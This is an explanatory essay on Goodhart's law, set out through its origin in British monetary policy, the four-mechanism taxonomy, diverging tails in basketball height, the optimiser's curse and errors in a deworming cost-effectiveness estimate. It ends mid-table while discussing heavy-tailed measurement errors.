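# Goodhart's law, diverging tails and the limits of optimising a vaguely specified good

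## How a good measure fails when it becomes a target

A school cannot directly observe how much its pupils are learning, so it gives them a standardised test. While little depends on the results, the scores are a fair guide, because pupils who understand more mathematics tend to answer more questions correctly. If the education authority then ties funding to the scores, teachers have a reason to drill the kinds of question that come up and to drop whatever the test leaves out, and scores can rise while learning does not. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) opens with this example and notes that researchers have described similar failures in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology. A statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control, a pattern usually called Goodhart's law after the British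 economist Charles Goodhart.

The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they care about. What they care about, here a good education, is called the true good. A proxy is useful because it correlates with the true good. Correlation is the degree to which two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, and at 1 each quantity can be calculated exactly from the other. Most pupils score near the middle of the distribution, and the rare scores at its extreme end form its tail. Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody tries to find or produce a high proxy score. A coach who picks the tallest of ten million applicants applies far more of it than one who picks the tallest of ten.

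A proxy can agree with the true good in almost every ordinary comparison and still differ from it on which option is best in the tail. This divergence sometimes does almost no harm, sometimes makes further effort useless, and sometimes does real damage, depending largely on why it occurs.

### Goodhart's remark and Strathern's restatement

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, during a dispute over whether the authorities could steer the economy through the quantity of money. The dispute centred on the demand for money, meaning how much money people and firms want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. If that demand was predictable, the quantity of money was a usable guide to spending and inflation. In his professional memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank assigned him to test whether it was, using British data. The results, published in 1970, showed that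 demand had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates, for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which also includes interest-bearing deposits.

The Bank used this work as one argument for a reform. Direct controls had limited lending by the main banks almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, interest rates alone could restrain lending, and the controls could be removed, as they were in 1971. In 1972 and 1973 bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation for broad money failed within a couple of years of its estimation. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the growth to the reform itself. The banks, now free to compete, offered such high rates on deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and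 depositing the money. This increased broad money without anyone buying anything.

M1 stayed well behaved through all this. Goodhart noticed the same pattern abroad. Between 1972 and 1974 such equations performed badly in most developed countries, and the central bank's preferred measure nearly always failed worst. In a joking footnote for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, Goodhart describes the footnote as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out argument in economics that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy become unreliable under the new one.

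The British evidence is a little weaker than it looks. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010), an account by a former Bank economist, dates the first published British target for money growth to July 1976, a year after the footnote. The breakdown of 1972–73 therefore came before any announced target, and followed from official reliance on the relationship and from the reform that this reliance helped to justify. Hotson also explains that M1 mostly left out wholesale deposits, the large sums that banks were now bidding for. M1 may have held up for that reason, whether or not anyone used it to guide policy. The pattern across countries supports the law better, though Goodhart offers it as an impression and gives no count.

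The version most people know came later and from outside economics. McIntyre (2000) traces it from Goodhart through Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, a study of the auditing of British universities, put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart described a relationship that stops predicting, whereas Strathern described a measure that stops being worth having. Both later versions also drop Goodhart's hedge, "tend to". Read strictly, Strathern's sentence is false of plenty of measures. For example, a coach who starts recruiting by height will still end up with better players than one who recruits at random.

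### Four mechanisms

So it matters which kind of failure is occurring. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then formalised them. Each possible state *s* of a system has a true value *G(s)* and a score *M(s)* on some metric. A "regulator", meaning anyone who has to choose among the states, cannot see *G*, so they set a threshold *c* and admit only states for which *M(s)* is at least *c*. Raising *c* increases the selection pressure. In basketball, the states are the candidates for a team, *M* is height and *G* is ability on the court. MIRI's *New paper*, a short summary of the same work, gives a basketball example for each mechanism.

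Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect measure. Suppose the metric equals the true good plus random noise. A candidate with a very high score then probably has both a high true value and a large amount of positive noise, so selecting for the score selects for both. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the best player of the time was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. The same mechanism is behind "tails coming apart", in which the highest scorers on one of two correlated measures tend not to be the highest on the other. Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

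In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual states in which the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. Nobody could have predicted this from the heights and performances of ordinary basketball players, because a different process produced his height. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish it from cases in which a single process operates throughout but the regulator's model of it is too simple. In those cases, a term too small to notice in the ordinary range can dominate at the extremes.

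Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the world instead of choosing among the things already in it. MIRI's example is a person who wants to be taller, observes that tall people are good at basketball, and takes up basketball. With height as the proxy, the same mistake would be a coach putting players in high-heeled shoes. The correlation is not spurious, since height does contribute to ability, but heels raise measured height without giving players the advantages of being tall. Unlike the other mechanisms, this one disappears if the coach goes back to choosing among people at their natural heights.

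The subtler causal cases involve a real improvement. Suppose scores on two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests than others. A teacher who trains everyone in test-taking may raise both sets of scores. But test-taking skill then no longer varies much between pupils, so scores on the first test predict scores on the second less well. Even if the training was worth doing, later decisions based on the first test will be worse than before.

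In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with their own aims exploits the gap between the proxy and the good. Aspiring basketball professionals, for example, lie about their height. Sometimes the other party anticipates how the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more prone it is to corruption. In other cases the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The usual example is a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. The teachers who drill for the test respond to a reward in the same way.

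### Two bell curves, with and without an edge

Regressional and extremal failure are easy to confuse because in both, the top scorer on the proxy turns out worse than its score suggested. A pair of correlated bell curves, one for the proxy and one for the true good, illustrates the large practical difference between them.

With two such curves, the average true good rises in a straight line with the proxy, even at extreme values. If the correlation is 0.8, each extra standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) on the proxy brings an average of 0.8 standard deviations of true good. Searching harder therefore always increases true good on average, and extremal Goodhart never appears. Regressional Goodhart still does, because the candidate with the highest proxy score is usually not the best one available and tends to be less good than its score suggests.

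In Garrabrant's example, no point can lie beyond a fixed distance from the centre, so the cloud of possibilities has a circular edge. If we draw *k* points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy score, the winner at first improves on both measures as *k* grows. Near the edge, its true good starts to fall, because the point with the highest possible proxy score has only average true good, and the winner approaches that point as *k* goes to infinity. With a correlation of 0.8 and an edge five standard deviations out, the winner's average true good, in standard deviations above the mean, is roughly as follows.

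| Points drawn (*k*) | True good of winner, no edge | True good of winner, with edge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1 million | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 1 billion | 4.9 | 1.7 |

In the middle column, more search always helps, but the selected point still has less true good than the best of a billion points, which scores about 6.1. In the right-hand column, a billion draws give a worse result than a hundred. An ordinary sample would show little sign of this, because the edge removes only about one point in 5,000.

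The reassuring results in the middle column depend on the bell curve. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed (huge errors are rare but common enough to dominate the extremes), searching harder can stop helping even without an edge. *On the strength of Goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes recent attempts to formally distinguish proxies whose pursuit serves the intended goal from those whose pursuit harms it.

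### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique of the four-way division, denies that regressional Goodhart is a case of Goodhart's law. Suppose taller players are better on average at every height. Height was a decent but imperfect guide to ability before anyone recruited by it, and it is no worse a guide among the tallest players. The regularity has not collapsed, as Goodhart's wording requires, and the measure has not stopped being good, as Strathern's wording requires. In the critic's view, the example shows only that people who cannot measure something perfectly will not optimise it perfectly, which is obvious without a law. The critic would reserve the name for failures beyond this unavoidable error, but grants that tails diverge more than most people expect.

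This seems right as history. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed", and the breakdown of 1972–73 was far more than random error in a measure. But the label is still worth keeping. Someone who faces only regressional Goodhart should keep choosing the highest proxy score and expect less from it, while someone who faces extremal Goodhart may need to stop early. Anyone who sees a top scorer disappoint has to work out which situation they are in, and having a name for the harmless one helps.

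The same critic finds the "adversarial" category too broad. It includes rewards whose maximum is in the wrong place, and rewards whose maximum is right but which push people the wrong way locally, such as a tax rule that penalises anyone who earns slightly more than a threshold. It also includes executives who inflate their earnings reports to collect a bonus, although they corrupt the information rather than the thing it describes. Another problem, which the critic has come to tolerate, is that three of the categories concern statistics or causes and the fourth concerns agents, so nobody can show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case.

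David Manheim replies that failures involving several agents are always single-agent failures underneath, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If so, "adversarial" describes who broke the proxy, and the other three labels describe how. A cheat can push a system into an extreme state or tamper with the metric directly, and in either case "adversarial" applies along with one of the other labels. Treating the labels as overlapping descriptions makes the taxonomy less tidy but probably more useful.

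In Goodhart's original case, there is no sign that the banks and borrowers of 1972 were trying to mislead the Bank of England. They were pursuing their own profit, which looks adversarial, but the rules had also changed around them. Goodhart later studied a more plainly adversarial situation in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models people who know that a prediction formula will be used to judge them and who alter the data that go into it, at a cost to themselves.

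### Definite goods and underdetermined ones

All four mechanisms assume that *G* gives every state a definite value, including states that nobody has seen. The regulator does not know this value, but the proxy's error is the distance from it. The assumption is reasonable for basketball, because a coach who doubts whether a nine-foot recruit can play can send the recruit onto the court. The good that a charity does with a donation is much harder to establish, but people who disagree about an estimate are mostly disagreeing about facts. The quality of the research behind a publication count, and of the chatbot answers that a learned score is supposed to track, is more open to argument but still fairly definite.

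Happiness, the best possible meal and the best possible world are harder cases. People can easily compare an ordinary good lunch with an ordinary bad one, and they largely agree. Several accounts of what makes a meal good fit those judgements but imply quite different meals for a cook with unlimited means. Perhaps nothing in how people use the word "good", or in what they care about, settles which account is right at that extreme. Such a good is underdetermined, meaning that ordinary use of the word settles the common comparisons but leaves the extreme ones open. The proxy's error then has no definite size at the extremes, so more careful measurement cannot reduce it. Education, the opening example, has something of both kinds of good. A child who can read is clearly better educated than one who cannot, but thoughtful people disagree about what the best possible education would be, and a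 perfect test would not settle that disagreement.

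## Choosing basketball players by height

Height is a good proxy for basketball ability. The average player in the National Basketball Association (NBA) was 6 feet 7 inches tall at the start of the 2024–25 season, according to Sports Illustrated's *What’s the Average Height of an NBA Player in 2025?*, while the average American man is 5 feet 9. A coach who knew nothing else about two strangers would do well to pick the taller one. But the tallest player in the league is only sometimes among the best. In 2025–26 the tallest was Victor Wembanyama, at 7 feet 4 inches, who has a real claim to be the best player in the world, according to Sports Illustrated's *Tallest NBA Players of 2025–26 (and All Time)*. Sports Illustrated's *The NBA’s Tallest Players of the 2026–27 Season* puts Tacko Fall first, at 7 feet 6 inches. He last played in an NBA game in 2021 and has a contract that splits his time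 between the NBA and a minor-league team.

*Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014), an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects cases of this kind. Thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. The richest people tend to be clever, but their wealth is much further above average than their intelligence is. Lewis gives graphical, intuitive and geometrical explanations of why this pattern is so common.

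### The ellipse, the toy model and the angle

A scatter plot can show each candidate as a point, with height on the horizontal axis and ability on the vertical axis. If both follow bell curves and are correlated, the points form a rough ellipse that slopes up to the right. Because an ellipse has no sharp corner, its rightmost point (the tallest candidate) lies a little below and to the right of its highest point (the best player). If the correlation is 0.7 and the ellipse extends three standard deviations from the average along each axis, the tallest candidate is only 2.1 standard deviations above average in ability. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower and brings the two points closer together.

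This ellipse joins points of equal density. The cloud thins out beyond it without ending, so a bigger sample fills a bigger ellipse of the same shape. Garrabrant's example instead has a hard circular boundary.

One reader of the essay objected that a picture like this only restates the pattern. Lewis's intuitive account explains more. A correlation below 1 means that other things matter too, and someone who is extreme in one respect has no particular reason to be extreme in the rest. Lewis imagines that wealth depends on two qualities, intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally and are independent of each other. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 are three above. The first group is richer on average because it is one standard deviation more intelligent. But the most conscientious of the ten is typically about 1.5 standard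 deviations above average, for a total of 5.5, whereas the most conscientious of the 500 is about 3 above, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger, slightly less intelligent group, even though higher intelligence always adds to wealth in this model.

In the geometrical account, the heights of *N* people, each measured from the average, define an arrow in *N*-dimensional space. The same people's abilities define a second arrow. The more closely the two sets of numbers agree, the smaller the angle between the arrows. When height and ability are both measured in standard deviations from average, the predicted ability is the height multiplied by the cosine of that angle. Unless the arrows point the same way, the cosine is less than 1, so the prediction is less extreme than the height, and the gap grows in proportion to how far the height is from average.

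Lewis mistakenly equates the cosine with R-squared, the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. The cosine is the correlation *r* itself. In the essay's example, the angle is 60 degrees and the cosine is 0.5, so people four standard deviations above average on one measure are on average two above on the other. That is correct for *r* = 0.5, which means an R-squared of 0.25. But the essay gives R-squared as 0.5, which would make *r* about 0.71 and the prediction 2.8 standard deviations. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, and only about one in 430 is at least 2.8 above, so the error makes the tails seem to diverge faster than they do.

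### What the top scorer is worth

The general pattern is regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, even though no force pulls them back towards the average. The tallest candidates are on average less exceptional in ability than in height, and the reverse is true of the best players.

For two correlated bell curves the arithmetic is short. Write *M* for a candidate's proxy score and *G* for the true good, each in standard deviations above its average. Then

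*G* = *rM* + √(1 − *r*²) × *Z*,

where *Z* stands for everything else that matters and follows a bell curve of its own, independent of *M*. Since *Z* averages zero, candidates who score *m* have an average true good of *rm*. The winner among *n* candidates therefore has an expected true good of *r* times the expected highest score. No simple exact formula gives that highest score, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a page by the writer Gwern, compares ways to compute it. It grows very slowly, at most in line with the square root of twice the natural logarithm of *n*. With *r* = 0.7, an illustrative figure and not a measured one for basketball, the results are as follows.

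| Candidates (*n*) | Expected top score | Expected true good of top scorer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 3.40 | 1.46 |

The gap is how far the winner's true good falls below their score. On average, it is also how far the winner falls below the best candidate in the pool, because the true goods are also *n* draws from a bell curve, and the highest of them has the same expected value as the highest score. Going from a hundred candidates to a million nearly doubles both the gap and the quality of the chosen player, measured from the average candidate. By that measure, a coach in this model who chooses by height gets 70 per cent of what a perfect judge of talent would get, however many candidates apply.

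### How often one candidate tops both lists

With two candidates, the chance that the higher scorer is also the better one is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, which is two in three when the correlation *r* is 0.5. The chance falls as the pool grows. In Gwern's simulations, for the top scorer to have an even chance of also being the best candidate, the correlation must be about 0.70 with six candidates, 0.78 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred. At a correlation of 0.7, the chance is a little over one in five with a hundred candidates and roughly 3 per cent with a million.

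In extreme-value statistics, two measures are independent in the far tail if the probability that one exceeds a high threshold, given that the other does, shrinks to zero as the threshold rises (de Carvalho and Ramos, 2012, *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*). Sibuya (1960), in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I*, stated a theorem giving a condition for this independence and observed that correlated bell curves meet it whenever *r* is below 1.

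Extreme height and extreme ability are "independent" only in the limit. With *r* = 0.7, about 53 per cent of the people who are more than one standard deviation above average in height are also that far above average in ability. The share falls to 32 per cent at two standard deviations, 17 per cent at three and about 8 per cent at four, and it tends to zero, as Sibuya's result requires. But only one person in 32,000 in the whole population is more than four standard deviations above average in ability, so people that extreme in height are still some 2,400 times as likely as anyone else to be that extreme in ability. De Carvalho and Ramos describe a second measure of dependence for such cases, which compares how quickly the joint and separate probabilities shrink. For bell curves, this measure approaches *r* as the threshold rises.

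The chance of a double winner also falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. Lysenko, Roy and Waeber found the same in simulations of skewed distributions related to the bell curve. Gwern's page overstates the decline by treating the chance as approaching 1/*n*, the figure for unrelated measures. At a correlation of 0.95, the chance among a million candidates is about one in three, but the page calls a double winner near-impossible. Its own simulations show a slower decline than 1/*n*. At a correlation of 0.25, going from ten candidates to twenty cuts the chance from 0.179 to 0.111, rather than halving it.

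Expecting the tallest player to also be the best is a poor standard. Gwern points out that even if height and ability had a correlation of 0.9999, there would eventually be a pool in which the tallest player is not the best, so finding such a pool is not evidence that height is unimportant. A club that insisted on a player who came first on every measure would also often reject the best player overall.

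### The optimiser's curse

A company that estimates the profit from several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate is subject to regression to the mean. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen project will on average do worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An estimate is unbiased if, averaged over the errors the analysts might have made, it equals the project's true value, which is what they would calculate with unlimited time and money.

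*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves in two steps that the highest estimate among a set of projects is, on average, at least as high as that project's true value. First, the project with the highest estimate has an estimate at least as high as that of the project that is really best, and a true value no higher, so its estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best project's does. Second, the best project's excess averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and which project is best does not depend on them.

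The average disappointment is greatest when all the projects are equally good, because the choice then rests entirely on error. If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three projects and 1.54 with ten. Real differences between the projects reduce it, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction in 2007 after a reader led them to an error in their simulation. With three projects whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, corrected from 0.22, and the company picks the best project 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21, corrected from 0.05, and the company picks correctly 92 per cent of the time. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment. If every plan for an oil field relies on the same guess about how much oil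 is there, a guess that is too high inflates all the estimates together without favouring any one plan.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the estimates, the analysts write down a prior distribution, which states how good projects of this kind tend to be and how much they vary. They also state how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then combines the two into a revised estimate for each project, and the company chooses by the revised figures. If everything follows a bell curve and all the estimates are equally accurate, the revised estimate is

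average + *r*² × (estimate − average),

where *r* is the correlation between estimates and true values. With *r* = 0.7, a project that seems £10 million better than average is probably about £4.9 million better. R-squared really does belong in this formula. Estimates and true values are now both in pounds, and error spreads the estimates more widely than the true values, so the correction has to undo that extra spread as well. If the prior is right, the chosen project will on average deliver its revised estimate.

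Others reached the idea independently. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions a paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", that applied the same kind of analysis a year after Smith and Winkler and received three citations in twenty years.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers the high ones without changing their order, so the company makes the same choice but expects less from it. When the noise is unequal, the correction can change the choice. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on one box says 50 and is exact. On each of the other nine, the label gives the true number plus the roll of one twenty-sided die minus the roll of another. The highest of those nine labels says 60, but each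 of the nine boxes holds 45 coins, so anyone who trusts the highest label gets five fewer coins than the exact box holds.

The better choice depends on how much the number of coins in such boxes usually varies. If the numbers vary around 45 with a standard deviation of 5, the revised estimate for the box marked 60 is about 49, and the certain 50 is better. If the standard deviation is 10, the revised estimate is 54 and the box marked 60 is the better bet, despite how it turned out. A chooser cannot tell from the labels alone which prior is right. Ben-Haim says the main difficulty with the Bayesian correction is that somebody has to supply the probabilities. A basketball coach can get them from long records of earlier players, but an executive weighing up an investment unlike any before it has much less evidence.

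### Why height seems to matter less inside the league

Somebody who studied only NBA players could easily conclude that height hardly matters. Suppose ability is the sum of height and skill, which count equally and are unrelated in the general population, and the league takes the top 1 per cent by ability. Among the players it admits, height and skill have a correlation of about −0.82, because a short man needs extraordinary skill to get in and a very tall man needs less. Stephen Curry, for example, is 6 feet 2 inches tall and is widely regarded as the greatest shooter in the game's history.

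This is Berkson's paradox, in which selecting people on the total of two qualities can create a negative correlation between them that does not exist in the population, or reverse a positive one. A reader of Lewis's essay gives the example of the SAT, the American university admission test. Mathematical and verbal scores are positively correlated across all applicants but reportedly negatively correlated within a single university, because each university tends to admit people with similar totals.

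The same selection lowers the correlation between height and overall ability, in the example from 0.71 among all men to about 0.30 among players. Height still contributes as much to ability as before, but the league's selection has removed most of the variation in ability that height could explain.

For bell curves, restricting the data to any narrow range of heights reduces the correlation, because it removes variation in height and leaves the variation in everything else. With an overall correlation of 0.7, the correlation is about 0.37 among the tallest tenth of candidates and only about 0.07 among the middle tenth. As another of Lewis's readers noticed, it is therefore misleading to describe diverging tails in bell curves as a relationship that weakens at the extremes.

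### Too much of a good thing

Lewis considers a rival explanation, that the proxy itself becomes harmful in large amounts. Extreme height might make a player less agile, and practising a fast serve might take time from the rest of a tennis player's game. Lewis thinks such hidden trade-offs are common, but doubts that every pair of measures whose tails diverge has one. In the toy model, the tails diverge without any trade-off. A real trade-off would be a case of extremal Goodhart, and there certainly is one at some height, since Robert Wadlow was so tall that he needed leg braces.

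Both explanations predict a disappointing winner, but they differ in how the average true good changes as the proxy increases. It keeps rising under plain regression to the mean, but levels off or falls if there is too much of a good thing.

Two studies of earnings have made this comparison with a real proxy, using conscripts' scores on military cognitive tests. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, examined 59,000 Swedish men. Ability rose strongly with wages overall, but above €60,000 a year it levelled off at about one standard deviation above average, and the top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. Someone using pay as a proxy for intelligence would gain nothing from looking beyond €60,000. The researchers had expected a plateau because they theorised that social background and accumulated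 advantages matter more than ability for the highest success.

Terviö's preliminary draft *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023) found no plateau in similar data on several hundred thousand Finnish men. Average test scores rose by 8 percentiles between the 80th and 90th percentiles of earnings, and by another 12 between the 90th percentile and the top 1 per cent of earners, whose average score was at the 80th percentile. Correlated bell curves would produce this steepening, because neighbouring percentiles are further apart in standard deviations near the top. Terviö could not explain why the two countries differ. The Finnish figures fit ordinary regression to the mean but the Swedish ones do not, so it is still unclear whether pay stops tracking ability at the top.

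### When the top scorer is the best bet

Even where the proxy does no harm in itself, an extreme score can be a bad sign if it suggests that luck played an unusually large part. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the highest performers may not have the highest expected ability in such cases. This can happen where success feeds on itself, as when people listen to a song because it is already popular. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American pop charts between 1980 and 2008. When an act had reached the top 20, its next single peaked, on average, between 40th and 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single, so a record company would have done better to sign one of them than the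 act at number one.

Height does not have this problem. A tape measure is about equally accurate for everyone, and being tall does not make a person grow. If the other qualities that make a good player follow the bell-curve model, with no heavy-tailed errors, average ability rises with height across the whole range. The tallest candidate is then probably not the best player, but the coach does not know who is, so Lewis is right that "your best bet remains your estimate". In a pool of a million, with a correlation of 0.7 between height and ability, the tallest candidate has only about a 3 per cent chance of being the best player, but every other candidate has a smaller chance. If two candidates' heights are one standard deviation apart, the taller is the better player about three times in four. Lewis would back a player of 6 feet 11 inches over one of 6 feet 4, and a coach with no other information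 should do the same, but should set the salary by the ability that height predicts and not by how rare the height is.

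## Ranking charities by estimated good done

A donor who wants to do the most good per dollar has to rely on estimates that can be very wrong. In 2011 GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches charities and recommends some to donors, checked a leading estimate in global health and found that calculation errors had made one treatment look about 100 times as cost-effective as it should have. By contrast, a coach who picks the tallest candidate can trust that the candidate really is tall, because a tape measure is seldom wrong by more than an inch.

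### The deworming estimate

The estimate came from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a major report that compared health programmes by their cost per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. DCP2 put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY, making it the report's second most cost-effective programme, behind hygiene promotion. A dollar spent on deworming appeared to do as much good as $34 spent on family planning. The chapter containing the estimate had 18 authors, including many of the leading experts, and advocates cited the figure widely.

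GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes months of correspondence with six scholars, which eventually produced the original spreadsheet. Nearly all the estimated benefit came from a single symptom, cognitive impairment caused by roundworm, and three errors had inflated it:

- The spreadsheet counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only 5 per cent of them did.
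- It misread a rate per 100,000 children as a count for a much smaller group, which overstated the number of cases by a further factor of about five.
- The official list of severity weights had swapped two entries, so the impairment had a weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024, on a scale where 1 is as bad as death.

Together, these errors overstated the burden of that symptom by a factor of roughly 1,850. Two smaller errors concerned another worm, and correcting them after the large ones made deworming look more cost-effective. With all five errors corrected, the cost came to $326.43 per DALY.

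The corrected figure probably understates deworming's value, since the calculation leaves out long-term effects. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80 per DALY, so the published figure was perhaps 9 to 23 times too favourable. GiveWell still thought deworming was highly promising, but no longer a candidate for the very top of the list.

A comparison with official figures would have exposed the problem. The spreadsheet implied that this one symptom caused about 11 million DALYs a year among Latin American children aged 5 to 14, whereas the official total for all effects of roundworm in that group was 31,000. In a follow-up, GiveWell argued that any specialist who reviewed the calculation would have noticed the problem.

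GiveWell looked into this estimate partly because it ranked so high, and partly because another study had put the cost at $280. Because the estimate was not chosen at random, the discovery is weak evidence about the rest of DCP2, but it is quite good evidence about what to expect near the top of such a list. In the comments under the post, a GiveWell researcher wrote that "we'd expect more extreme estimates to suffer from more extreme measurement error".

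### What sorting does to a few large errors

A donor who picks from the top of a list of charities ranked by estimated effect faces the optimiser's curse again, but with errors that can be much larger than the real differences between the charities. Large overestimates move charities to the top, where donors look, and nobody is likely to check the charities that large underestimates have moved to the bottom.

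Suppose there are 1,000 charities, whose true worth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10. The estimates are exact for 995 of them. The other five charities are no better or worse than the rest on average, but their estimates are each too high by between 100 and 1,000. By most standards this list is very accurate, because it puts a randomly chosen pair of charities in the right order 99.5 per cent of the time.

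The top-ranked charity is nevertheless certain to be one of the five, since none of the others can score above 10. Its expected true worth is about 5.54, slightly more than the 5.5 expected from a charity chosen at random, because true worth can still affect which charity ranks first when two of the five have nearly equal errors. A donor who divides money equally among the charities at the top of the list gets the following results.

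| Charities funded, from the top | Average true worth |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.5 |
| 500 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 9.4 |
| 70 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 |

Being selective helps a lot at first. Funding about 70 charities gives the best results, because the five bad estimates are then a small part of the total. Funding fewer gives worse results, and the top ten do no more good on average than the top 500.

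### When harder selection stops paying

In the bell-curve model of basketball, average ability rose with height however tall the candidates were. Whether the average worth of charities also keeps rising with their estimates depends on how common huge errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), a LessWrong post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, gives conditions for both outcomes. The estimate is *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is a charity's true worth and *X* is the error, assumed to be independent of *V*. The donor considers only charities whose estimate is at least *t*, and then raises *t*.

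The error is light-tailed if large errors become rare faster than an exponential curve falls, as they do in a bell curve. In that case, as *t* rises, the average worth of the selected charities grows without limit if *V* has no upper limit, and approaches the upper limit of *V* if there is one.

If the error *X* is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true worth *V*, the average worth of the selected charities falls back to the average for all charities. "Heavy-tailed" here means subexponential, so when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself. Power laws, in which the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks like a fixed power of 1/*x*, have this property. "Sufficiently heavier" means that values of *V* above *t* are rarer than values of *X* above *t* by a factor that grows somewhat faster than *t*.

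When true worth has a heavier tail than the error, the theorem applies with their roles reversed. A very high estimate mostly reflects very high worth, and the expected error approaches its average. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore harmless if the differences in worth between charities are even more extreme.

The proof depends on how much a charity's worth improves its chance of reaching the threshold. If the threshold is 100, a charity worth 10 needs an error of at least 90 to pass, and a charity worth 1 needs an error of at least 99. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the better charity is more than 5,000 times as likely to pass, so the charities that pass are overwhelmingly good ones. If the chance of an error above *x* instead shrinks like 1/*x*², the better charity is only 21 per cent more likely to pass. Its advantage falls to 2 per cent at a threshold of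 1,000, and as the threshold rises further, the charities that pass come to resemble a random sample.

A complete proof also has to rule out two other ways a charity could reach a high threshold. The charity might be good enough to pass without help from error, but the assumption about the tail of *V* makes this too rare to matter. Its worth and its error might also both be fairly large. With bell curves this is the usual way to get a high total, but with subexponential errors it is much less likely than a single huge error.

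### From useless to harmful

Thomas and Kwa call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic", but a donor who suffers it does no worse on average than one who picks charities at random. This is because the error is independent of *V*. For any given error, a charity passes the threshold only if its *V* exceeds some cut-off, and the charities above a cut-off cannot be worse on average than all charities together. One reader objected that doing no better than random choice is hardly a catastrophe. Kwa replied that the word was meant to recall "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning system loses a skill it had learned.

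El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use different terms. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. "Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier, which is possible even with independent errors. In the example above, moving from 70 charities to five is harmful in this sense, though the result never falls below the average of 5.5. Formally, the law is weak if the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers falls to about zero, and strong if it becomes negative.

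They work through several combinations of goal and error, all independent except in the last row.

| True good | Error | Average good as selection hardens |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | Keeps rising |
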